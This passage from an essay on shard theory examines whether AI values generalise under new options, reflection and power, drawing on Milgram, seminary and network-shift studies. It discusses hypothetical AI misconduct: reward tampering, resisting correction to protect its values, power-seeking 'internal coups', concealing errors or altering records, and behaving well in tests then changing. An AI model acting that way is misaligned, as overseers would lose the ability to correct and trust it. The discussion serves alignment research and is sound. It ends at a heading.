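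Armstrong sees asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems. An alternative is to combine the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it should produce happy people or videos of happy people, and has a budget of 100. A video costs 1 and making a person happy costs 10. If the agent maximizes the sum of the two totals, it makes 100 videos and helps nobody. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, it spends half its budget on each, making 50 videos and helping five people. This is wasteful but much better than the first result.

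On AXRP, Filan objected that some candidate extrapolations are direct opposites. His wish for a high bank balance could extrapolate to always wanting one, or to wanting one until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. No compromise satisfies both, and an average might leave him indifferent to money. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal is no more plausible than a sudden doubling, and that such oddities largely cancel out. Whether they do depends on how the candidates are weighted. If an unchanged value of 1 has 80% of the weight, and a reversal to −1 and a doubling to 2 have 10% each, the average is 0.9. If the unchanged value and the reversal have 50% each, the average is zero.

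So the agent needs a good reason to favor the unchanged value from the start. Armstrong would appeal to simplicity, to the fact that people's other values don't reverse without cause, and to people's statements that they don't want them to. The same kind of reasoning leads people to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and it seems adequate for the blockchain case. It doesn't help the agent choose between particle speed and comfort, because both are simple and plausible.

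### Are most alignment failures of this kind?

Armstrong now argues more broadly that most alignment failures are failures to generalize values. One example is an agent that exploits a proxy by continuing to optimize a measure in conditions where it no longer tracks what the designers wanted. Reward tampering also fits, because the agent has gained an option that separates the reward signal from the goal it stood for. He concludes that developers should work on value generalization directly, and that greater general capability won't provide it, since an AI may work out what people would want and still pursue something else.

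The claim is plausible for failures in which the system attaches a value to the wrong concept or doesn't apply it to a new option. It fits less well when the system applies a value correctly but a stronger one outweighs it. Armstrong himself has cautioned that a solution to everything solves nothing. The grouping would be most useful if a method that solved one of these problems also helped with the others.

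So far the main evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The standard agent had learned to go right. It got the coin in 59.1% of levels, hardly better than the 55.5% for a program that moved right and jumped at random.

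Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between two pictures representing the candidates, the agent practiced on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. It then got the coin 71.7% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it 65.4% of the time. The researchers also saw their agent turn back for a coin that the standard agent ignored.

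The improvement is real, but the test was easy. The agent could see the coin throughout, so it only had to separate two familiar features, and it could explore the new levels before its behavior mattered. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to test how widely the method works. *Concept Extrapolation* holds that systems need continued retraining during use, but this again raises Byrnes's worry that an AI whose desires keep adjusting will also learn from its trainers' mistakes.

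Outside a game, the relevant concept may be missing from the description the system receives. Armstrong tested this on a 2026 Claude model with a prompt in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this one is not a real human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was certainly human. It mentioned Diogenes, who answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken, but it did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong had worded the prompt to mislead, and many people would probably have given the same answer.

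## What happens to contextual values when the system reflects on them?

The conceptual changes in the previous section came from learning about the world. A capable agent also learns about itself, including which values influence its decisions and when. Reflection is an agent's reasoning about its own values and how they should change. Reflection could repair a brittle value, because an agent that notices a gap in the value can close it, but it could also lead the agent to drop the value.

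### How an agent discovers its own shards

Turner expects reflection to develop because self-knowledge improves prediction. He imagines wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he doesn't know that the bag will activate this desire, he will wrongly predict that he will walk past it and leave the house without eating. An AI that keeps learning to predict its observations has the same problem, because its next observations depend partly on its actions. Turner therefore expects it to learn roughly which shards influence which decisions, and how training is changing those shards.

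Such an agent would also find that its values interfere with each other. Turner's diamond agent has one shard for acquiring diamonds, which is active in most situations, and another for looking at them, which is active when diamonds are nearby. Suppose some diamonds are nearby and the agent has a brief chance to acquire a hundred more somewhere else. If the looking shard is stronger at that moment, the agent goes to look and misses the chance. It could have acquired the remote diamonds first and still looked at the nearby ones afterwards.

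Changing the agent to avoid such losses serves both shards, so both influence the agent toward making the change. This is the "values handshake" in Turner's story. The resulting policy applies in all contexts and trades off the things the shards respond to, such as diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds and games won. The contextual influences thereby become something like a utility function.

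Once that has happened, a value in the policy can no longer fail to activate. But in Turner's account, the handshake is among the shards active at the time. His agent has a weak shard for human approval, which activates mainly near people in the original training setting. If the agent redesigns itself alone on a server farm, that shard might have no influence on the outcome, and failing to activate that one time would permanently exclude it from the policy.

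### Why the agent would protect its values

In Turner's story, the agent starts protecting its values before the handshake. If it mainly values diamonds, it rejects plans that would make it stop valuing them because it predicts that those plans would lead to fewer diamonds. It needs no separate drive to preserve its values. People reason similarly when they avoid heroin because they know what it would do to their motivation.

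The agent has to guard against continued training, among other things. If seeking power helps with many tasks, reward will keep strengthening the power-seeking shard relative to the others. That shard might also be more active in deployment than it was in training, or it might lead the agent to quickly modify itself in ways that entrench the shard, which Turner calls an "internal coup". The agent could respond by limiting how strongly each shard activates, or by setting tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. Turner thinks an AI is better able to do this than a person, because it can read and edit its own parameters and test changes on copies.

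This argument applies only to values that influence the decision about whether to change. Thomas Kwa (2022) points out in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* that if a shard does nothing to prevent changes to its own goals, something else will overwrite them. The argument also applies equally to good and bad values, because an agent attached to a proxy has the same reason to resist correction as one attached to the intended goal.

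The timing of self-protection therefore matters. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* argues that an agent that reflects too early will lock in simple goals that nobody wanted, and that one that reflects too late will already have begun to exploit flaws in the reward. The critique was first titled "Shard theory alignment requires magic". The critic uses "magic" to mean steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out, including controlling when the agent locks in its goals.

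Turner doubted that there is a single narrow window with failure on either side, and thought value formation might turn out to be robust to most choices developers make. The critic asked how anyone would find that out beforehand. Another participant was already running experiments that might help explain reflection. They added that their own values were not locked in, because they still changed their moral views in response to new information. The critic said it would be surprising if such experiments could predict when an agent will start acting to preserve its goals.

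### Soares's bomb

Soares argues that self-protection does not determine where reflection ends, because an agent can resolve a conflict between its values in more than one way. People probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people who are out of sight. They might instead decide that their reluctance to kill face to face is a quirk, and that people in front of them deserve no more concern than people in an abstract scenario.

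When people reflect on conflicting feelings, they don't always side with the stronger one. Soares gives the example of someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, they might side with the unease.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose an agent remembers 100 decisions in which it could have hurt someone. In 30 of them the person was present and the agent avoided the harm. In the other 70 the person was far away and the agent ignored the harm. It now looks for the rule with the lowest cost, where

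cost = number of clauses in the rule + 2 × share of past decisions the rule would reverse.

| Rule | Clauses | Cost if all decisions count equally | Cost if face-to-face decisions count five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming people who are present, ignore harm to others | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Avoid harming anyone | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ignore harm | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If all the decisions count equally, the agent stops caring about harm. If the face-to-face decisions count for more, perhaps because the feelings were stronger, it starts caring about everyone. If it is more reluctant to reverse past decisions, so that the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, it keeps its inconsistent rule under either weighting. Training that shaped only the 100 decisions would not have determined which of these methods the agent uses.

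Turner agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways, and said the subject needed more serious thought, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he stood by his basic argument that if the diamond shard is strong when the agent settles its values, the agent will reject any settlement that produces no diamonds.

He also suggested which shards reflection is likely to remove. A shard for mocking a rival group directly opposes kindness, and the agent can plan around it and remove it if it has little influence on the agent's thinking about itself. By contrast, a shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples conflict only over materials and energy. The agent can satisfy both by dividing its resources, for instance by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

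This is reassuring about diamonds but less so about safety, because a prohibition directly opposes whatever it forbids. If an assistant's aversion to deception keeps blocking plans that its other values favor, the aversion resembles the shard for mocking the rival group more than the shard for staples. By Turner's criterion, it would have to be strong, and active during reflection, to survive.

### Urges and endorsed values

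One commenter expected the outcome of reflection to depend mainly on the few shards most closely tied to the agent's planning, such as shards for doing science or seeking power. Wanting ice cream when you see it is different from believing that eating ice cream is valuable in itself, and people plan around such urges. The commenter suspected that an AI's safety-related values would be like this urge, peripheral to its main thinking.

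Another commenter replied that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could put the agent in situations that make it reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This remedy fits shard theory, but it is harder to apply than Turner's early trials with diamonds and sapphires, which took place while the agent was too unaware to game its training. An agent that can reason about its own values may also realize that it is in training, and may say it wants more diamonds to earn the reward without coming to want them.

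Thomas Larsen doubts, for a similar reason, that values are stable under reflection. He has a habit of eating sugary things, but would try to remove it if he were designing himself from scratch. When an AI modifies itself or builds a successor, it might likewise leave out some of the habits that made it look nice in training.

A commenter answered that people reject a craving like this one because little else in them supports it and it interferes with their other values. People don't generally come to dislike altruism, and teenagers who become nihilists usually get over it soon. Larsen replied that an AI's good behavior may depend on a balance among many shards, and that losing a few could upset that balance. He also expected shards that seek power and preserve themselves to become more dominant, though he called both arguments vague and gave them little credence. The evidence from people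 is also hard to apply to AI, because people reflect while others keep pressing them to behave decently.

### Value systematization

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how narrow values could become broad ones as an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. An agent revising its beliefs has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, but when it revises its values, it has to balance simplicity against preserving the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. The formula above is a crude version of this trade-off.

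Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. Their theory answers questions that the separate intuitions left open, but it overrides some of those intuitions. A more conservative example is extending concern from the people around us to a much wider circle.

Systematization could cure a failure to activate. Suppose an assistant learned to admit mistakes to users and not to exaggerate its results, but neither habit activates when it works alone through a queue of files. If it comes to see both as instances of not misleading anyone, the broader value also covers altering a record. The trouble is that the same habits are also instances of other broad values, such as keeping users' trust, and an assistant with that value might alter the record to keep it. Ngo lists several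 ways in which an AI's early values might combine:

| Early values | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

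Ngo considers the first two helpful. In the other two, the early values might cause little trouble at first, because extreme misbehavior would conflict with many of the AI's other values. Systematization can remove that protection. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He is therefore skeptical of shard-based arguments that the risk from AI is very low.

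The change may also come late. Ngo compares the AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. If new situations trigger systematization, an AI could pass every test with its early values intact, then revise them once it gains new options.

Ngo describes two ways an AI's values might merge into broader ones. Training favors simple solutions, so it might merge them without any deliberate reasoning by the AI. Or the AI might work out how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and further training might then build its conclusions into the network. Values can also become narrower, which he calls concretization. An AI that wants resources might come to want only money if money is the only resource in its later training. The two processes can work together. If all but one of an AI's values fit under a single broad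 value, the remaining one, such as a prohibition, looks disproportionately complex, and the AI may lose it.

AI systems may systematize their values less than philosophers do. People rarely systematize their taste in food, and Ngo thinks early advanced AIs may be more conservative than people, because larger networks have less need to simplify. He acknowledges that the whole account is very speculative.

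Several commenters on *Value systematization* doubted that even people systematize their values much. One asked why an agent would not simply follow whichever value feels strongest at the moment, as people do all the time. Another thought that many self-described utilitarians have a verbal theory that conflicts with their other motives. A third compared moral skill to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions with experience. An agent that learned this way would keep its values in familiar cases, but its list of exceptions would give it little guidance in a case unlike any on the list.

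### Does a planner take over?

Ruthenis describes a stronger form of this process in *Value Formation* (2022). In the haunted-house exchange he had argued that a planner studies a person's shards and turns them into explicit rules; here it eventually replaces them. The planner begins as a tool the shards use to solve problems. Because it cannot read their inner workings, it infers each shard's purpose by observing when the shard activates and imagining how it would respond in other situations. It then looks for a single goal behind several shards, pursues that goal directly and disregards the original shards.

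His example is a vain man who grew up wealthy and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. After reflection, he concludes that what he values is high status. He would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

The order of events can change the result of reflection. Suppose someone likes pictures of spiders, enjoys reading about them and panics when one is near. In a country with few spiders, the panic rarely occurs, and the person concludes that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere with many, they may decide they like spiders only from a distance, or they may suppress the fear. If they had experienced all three reactions equally often from the start, they might have concluded that spiders are neat but frightening. So when a system reflects on its values, it may give too little weight to those that have rarely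 been activated.

Ruthenis feared that an AI that values people might decide it likes humanity only as an example of something more abstract, and trade humanity away as the man trades his cars. People resist some trades of this kind, such as replacing a loved one with a "better" one. He doubted that developers could reliably build that resistance into an AI, and became skeptical of any plan that relies on giving an AI good initial values.

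Turner saw no reason why the shards would lose control to the planner. If a shard for caring about people helps to direct the planning, it should steer the planning away from plans in which people die. Foster's objection in the haunted-house exchange, that people have no separate planner that could take over, also applies here.

Ruthenis later doubted part of his account. In reply to Ngo, he asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value some simpler W that underlies them. It might use W as a shortcut while still checking the results against X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob and goes into economic policy might promote everyone's welfare, but only for Alice and Bob's sake. People do forget that such a goal was a means, but Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would not.

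Ngo answered that narrow values are often too vague to check anything against. Someone with one rule against lying and another against causing harm may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not have settled what counts as lying. Each reply seems right about some values. Love for two particular people can remain a clear standard as a person's plans become more abstract, but honesty is a less clear standard for the assistant that discovers it has a thousand copies.

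Human reflection also doesn't always look like bargaining among shards. Kwa traces a concern for animal suffering partly to its high status in Kwa's culture and partly to abstract thought, which suggested that animals suffer much as people do. Kwa also went vegan for a month to gain moral clarity, and decided that someone who doesn't associate animals with food has better moral intuitions. That decision was a judgment about which version of oneself to trust, and it is hard to predict from the strengths of the shards.

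Kwa therefore hopes that an AI will settle its values by some predictable process before it begins philosophical reflection alien to people. Even a predictable process could go wrong. A few shards might eliminate the rest, or the shards that make the AI accept correction might lose influence because they stay unsophisticated while others become smarter.

### When reflection helps and when it makes things worse

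Another of Ruthenis's examples shows how reflection can help and how it could fail. A camper in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching noises at night and becomes alert without knowing why. On reflection, they realize the alarm protects them from predators. They can now camp away from noisy waterfalls, watch for strange smells and teach their children to do the same, although none of this would have triggered the original alarm. The same understanding lets them dismiss the alarm in a forest where they are sure there are no predators. This is sensible if the alarm protected them only from predators, but if it also protected them from falling branches, they are now ignoring a useful warning.

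Reflection repairs a value when the agent correctly identifies what the value is about and the value is active and strong enough to influence the revision. It also helps if the agent checks a proposed broader value against cases where the old one was clear, and reconsiders if the two conflict. The revision should be reversible until people have seen how the agent behaves under it. Self-protection makes this harder, because an agent that has settled its values has a reason to prevent further changes.

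Reflection helps most with two of the four ways the assistant could come to conceal its error, non-activation and unrecognized options, which are gaps in the coverage of a sound value. It helps less when other values outweigh honesty, since an agent simplifying its motives may drop a value that is usually outweighed. Reflection can also make a wrong target worse. An assistant that values sounding candid only in conversation does limited harm. If it reflects on that value and endorses it, it may sound candid in everything it does, still never name the error, and resist the training that would have taught it to do so.

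## Do human values hold up under new options and new power?

People are shard theory's main example of contextual values that work. Someone who moves abroad, changes jobs or comes into money usually still cares about much the same things. But good conduct in one setting can be a poor guide to conduct in another. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) cites a 1928 finding that people who were likely to be honest in one situation were not particularly likely to be honest in the next.

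### Orders to hurt a stranger

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger if an experimenter told them to. Members of the public came to Yale University for what they believed was a study of learning. Each was a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with set phrases.

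In the standard version, the teacher could hear the learner cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 teachers continued to 450 volts. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists had predicted that most people would stop by 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, and that only 4% would reach 300.

Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought their results together. These are some of them:

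| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner cries out in the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the next room does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
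| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience fell the closer the victim was to the participant. Each version's obedience rate is imprecise on its own, since 16 out of 40 people obeying is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. But the effect of closeness was clear when Haslam and colleagues analyzed the versions together.

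The experimenter's pressure seems to have mattered even more. In the toy model from earlier sections, the odds of obeying depend on the gap between the scores for obeying and refusing. If we treat the 40 teachers as 40 choices by a single agent, the gap in the standard version is ln(25/15), or about 0.5. It falls by 0.9 when the learner is brought into the room, by 1.7 when the experimenter leaves, and by 4.2 when the teacher chooses the voltage. This comparison is rough because the teachers were different people.

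### What did the laboratory activate?

Turner uses these experiments to argue that shard theory makes real predictions. People obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, but not because someone has shown them a dog or a bright blue painting. On his reading, the laboratory strongly activated shards for deferring to authority and keeping social situations smooth, because rewards in similar settings had formed those shards. He adds that, under the theory, normal people would be unlikely to become particularly deferential around chihuahuas.

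Almost no theory would have predicted that, so a better test is whether a theory predicts which features of the laboratory mattered. The prestige of the setting apparently mattered little, since Haslam and colleagues found that Milgram's move from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport had no significant effect. When the experimenter left and an apparent fellow participant took charge of the voltage, 11 of 20 teachers still went to the maximum.

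The evidence better supports the social half of Turner's reading. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe an analysis that sorted versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping meant openly defying the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants continued to the maximum shock in versions where it did, compared with 11% in versions where it did not. Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude".

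Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's wishes and don't feel fully responsible for the result. Others describe the teachers as "engaged followers" who identified with science and wanted to help it. Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram's account, noting that people obeyed just as often when the cover story was a commercial marketing test instead of a memory study. But when obedient teachers later divided up the responsibility, they assigned the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. A shard theorist could fit any of these explanations by naming a different shard, so the experiments are weak evidence for shard theory over its rivals.

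The results also exaggerate how badly people's values failed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reports that many of the teachers doubted that the shocks were real. A teacher who thought they were fake had much less reason to refuse. The paper also reports that interviewers pressed the teachers afterwards to describe what they had done as obedience. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script.

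However, obedience does not depend on that doubt. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes experiments with about 800 volunteers, only 27 of whom disobeyed the researcher's orders. In some of these experiments the shocks were real, and people who sent them under orders felt less guilt and less empathy for the victim's pain than people who were free to choose.

In Grzyb and Dolinski's partial replication, 36 of 40 people (90%) continued to 150 volts, where the researchers ended the procedure for ethical reasons. They had also removed the learner's final demand to be let out, so this rate is not comparable with Milgram's 62.5%. Among participants who first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 reached 150 volts. The difference was not statistically significant, although this group needed more urging.

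### The man in the doorway

Darley and Batson gave 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary a harmless task, which was to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about careers and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a wounded stranger after two religious officials pass him by. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

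Among students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those due immediately and 10% of those who were late. On several occasions a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a critique of their statistics, argues that the sample was far too small to show this. Ten of the 19 students given the parable helped, compared with 6 of the 21 given the other topic. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points fewer helpers with the parable to 54 points more. The parable may have had a large effect that the experiment would probably have missed.

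The students' accounts are more useful here than the rates. Almost all of those in a hurry later mentioned that the man might have needed help, but many hadn't realized this while they were near him. Like the person who accepts the haunted-house bet without thinking of spiders, they didn't see that they had a decision to make. Others noticed, decided not to stop, and arrived anxious. Someone was waiting for them, so they were choosing which of two people to help. Both groups walked past the man, but in terms of the four failures, concern for him was inactive in some students and outweighed in others.

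### Contraception and the number of children

Contraception, discussed earlier as evidence about evolution, also bears on what happens to people's own values when technology changes what they can do. Two participants argued about this under Soares's critique of the diamond story.

One of them thought human care for children had survived well, since most people with access to contraception and the internet have not given up on having children.

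The other replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise. People can now have sex without having children, look after pets instead of babies, and spend their money on other things. Technology has separated satisfactions that used to come together. Some people have extended their wish to prevent suffering so far that they think nobody should be born. A birth rate that stays below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman eventually leaves no descendants.

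The first participant answered that no country has a uniform birth rate, because some people want large families despite having every alternative. This variation could eventually reverse a population decline. To use invented numbers, if 90% of a population has 1.2 children per woman, 10% has 4, and all children grow up to behave like their parents, the population falls to about 66% of its original size after two generations but reaches 141% after four.

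This is a good reply to the prediction of extinction, but it does little to show that values are robust. The recovery happens because families with one set of values replace families with another, which doesn't require any individual's values to hold up.

Falling birth rates show how hard it was to tell, before contraception, how much people wanted children. They don't show that parents care less about the children they have. Sex produced children whether or not anyone wanted them, much as the apple-collecting agent's shields were useful whether or not it valued them for their own sake. Once people could have sex without having children, the number of children depended on how much people wanted them compared with everything else they wanted. An AI might similarly behave well because doing so gets it something else it wants, and a new tool could let it get that thing without behaving well.

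### Why don't people wire up their brains?

Defenders of shard theory also use the example of electrodes in the brain's reward system, which could produce more pleasure than anything in ordinary life. Many people know this, and some could afford full-time carers to keep them alive while they used the electrodes, yet one defender knew of nobody who had done so for recreation. Shard theory's explanation is that by the time people hear about the electrodes, they already care about their friends, their work or their dog, and can predict that they would neglect all of these.

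This is good evidence that people don't simply maximize reward, but weaker evidence that their values generalize well, since brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, and few surgeons would agree to it. The people who decline have also never felt the stimulation. Rats that have felt it will run across an electrified grid for more, and may press a lever for 24 hours or longer until they collapse, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a review of brain surgery for drug dependence, mentions heroin users who felt intense, heroin-like euphoria when surgeons stimulated their brains.

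A critic in the same discussion observed that people exploit their reward systems all the time by easier means, such as video games, social media and fentanyl. The defender replied that he meant direct stimulation, and that his theory best explains why most people limit their easier pleasures. But he accepted that new sources of reward are often disastrous, as alcohol was for some hunter-gatherer peoples when they first encountered it.

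So people's values seem to protect them best before they try a new reward, and only if they foresee what it will do. Turner accepts that they need this foresight when he advises keeping cocaine away from a child until the child can understand the consequences.

Values can sometimes recover afterwards too. Some people have used new technology against a craving, rather than to satisfy one as in the argument about electrodes. In one group covered by the addiction review, 42 of 78 people who had surgery on part of the reward system to treat their dependence were abstinent four years later. Results in a smaller group were worse, with a relapse rate of 57.5% after more than six months.

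### Does power change people or reveal them?

The best-known experiment on power is a poor guide to its effects. In the Stanford Prison Experiment, students assigned to be guards mistreated those acting as prisoners, and textbooks have long presented this as proof that a powerful role makes people cruel. Lönnqvist draws on archival research showing that the researchers coached the guards to create fear and powerlessness, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. When the BBC Prison Study put people in similar roles without coaching, coercion did not take hold and the participants organized themselves more equally.

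The Stanford guards' behavior may therefore be better evidence about following instructions than about having power. Lönnqvist also argues that journals and the media favor bleak findings about human nature. In three introductory textbooks, topics such as conformity and aggression received about four times as many pages as helping and cooperation, so famous experiments probably make human values look more brittle than they are.

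Milgram's experiments contain a better test. Teachers who could choose the voltage had the same power over the learner as those ordered to raise it, but only one in 40 went to the maximum. In another version, a participant and two actors each proposed a voltage and the lowest proposal was used, so the participant could hold the shocks down. The actors always asked for more, but only 7 of the 40 participants let the voltage reach 450.

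These results suggest that power over a stranger does not by itself overcome the reluctance to hurt them. But the teachers had nothing to gain from stronger shocks, while people outside the laboratory are often tempted by power because it gets them something they want.

A more direct test would measure people's values first, then give a random subset of them power and a way to profit from it. If power mostly reveals values, people who cared about others beforehand should still treat them well. If power changes values, even those people should start to treat others worse. Shard theory suggests a third possibility, that power puts people in a context that activates different shards. Someone might then behave badly in office and become considerate again after leaving. To detect this, researchers would have to test people again after they lose power.

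### What the human example shows about AI

Of the four failures, these studies most clearly support outweighing. Many of Milgram's teachers were visibly distressed while they obeyed, which is hard to explain unless their concern for the learner was active. The evidence for non-activation comes mainly from the hurried seminarians, and it is weaker because people may prefer to remember that they didn't notice someone needed help.

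The effect of distance seems to come partly from a value with the wrong target. The learner's supposed pain was the same on either side of the wall, so a value attached purely to his welfare should not have weakened when he was out of sight. Soares's bomb example shows the same inconsistency. Some seminarians also offered help that did not fit the man's needs, insisting on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ even after he said that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest.

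The closest case to an unrecognized option is the version of Milgram's experiment in which the teacher read the questions while someone else gave the shocks. In that version, 37 of 40 teachers continued to the end. A reluctance to shock people may not fully apply to helping someone else do it. But the teachers probably understood that they were contributing, so they may just have felt less responsible.

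People therefore show all the failures to some degree, but their values remain good enough for ordinary life. How reassuring this is about AI depends partly on how much power is involved. A person who becomes a president or a billionaire still thinks at the same speed and needs thousands of others to carry out their plans, whereas a very capable AI might copy itself, edit its own values and act faster than anyone could respond.

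People also help each other act on their values. Milgram found that obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two colleagues refused to go along. One participant in the argument about birth rates noted that human morality developed while individuals had little power, and that it can still shape whole societies because it helps people act together. An AI that could achieve its aims without anyone's cooperation would not have colleagues to restrain it, so its values would have to hold up without that support.

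## How do neural networks behave when conditions differ from training?

Neural networks are in one way easier to study than people, because researchers can train a network repeatedly, change one condition at a time, and look inside it afterwards. Much of the early work used image classifiers, which are networks that assign pictures to categories. A classifier has no values in shard theory's sense, but it too has to apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar cases.

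Three findings from 2020 to 2023 suggest different ways a system could behave in a new situation. It could follow a proxy for a value, apply the value more reliably as it becomes more competent, or stop acting on the value. These findings are dated, since they come from networks much smaller than current language models.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data, and on test data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position would have fit these pictures. The network learned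 to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

Nothing in the training pictures favored shape over position. Which one the network used depended on the kind of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by color were using the smell of the paint.

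A value that worked like this would have the wrong target. More tests from the same source would not reveal the error, and more training data might not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts.

### Accuracy that carries over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reached a more encouraging result. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, including modern networks and much older methods, on both ordinary test data and data from a changed source. After a standard rescaling, the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on a well-known set of small photographs and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years than the training images, it accounted for 98.4%.

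In tests on data that differed from the training data, models typically lost accuracy, but those that did better on ordinary data also did better on the changed data. Training a model for longer or on more data improved its accuracy on both, following the same trend. If values behaved this way, developers could make them more reliable in new situations just by making the system better at its training tasks.

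The pattern has exceptions. In one task, models that detect tumors in tissue images were tested on images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on the new ones. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals therefore did not predict which of these models would fail.

Values may also behave differently from accuracy, because greater ability does not correct a wrong goal. A classifier's score doesn't separate the network's ability from its goal.

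### Drift towards a default

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, on eight datasets of images and text, networks responded to unfamiliar inputs less erratically than people often expect. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using the input.

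Each layer of a network multiplies the signal by learned weights and adds learned constants. Their explanation is that a familiar input lines up well with the weights, so its signal stays strong, while an unfamiliar input lines up less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output.

If a value's influence shrank in the same way, the system would fall back on a default set by the mix of responses in its training data. Suppose 95% of an assistant's training examples call for complying with a request and 5% call for refusing. The best response that ignores the content of the request is to comply with probability 95%. An assistant that drifted towards this default would comply with almost every strange request, including those it should refuse.

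Developers can sometimes choose a safer default. Kang and colleagues set up an image-classification task with ten categories in which a correct label scored 1, a wrong label scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. A blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best single answer to give for every image. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option, and it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

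This is more automatic than the caution Millidge proposed, since the network doesn't have to represent its own uncertainty. But it depends on the input looking unfamiliar, and each step of altering a record looks ordinary. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they studied single decisions, not long tasks.

### Agents that miss the point

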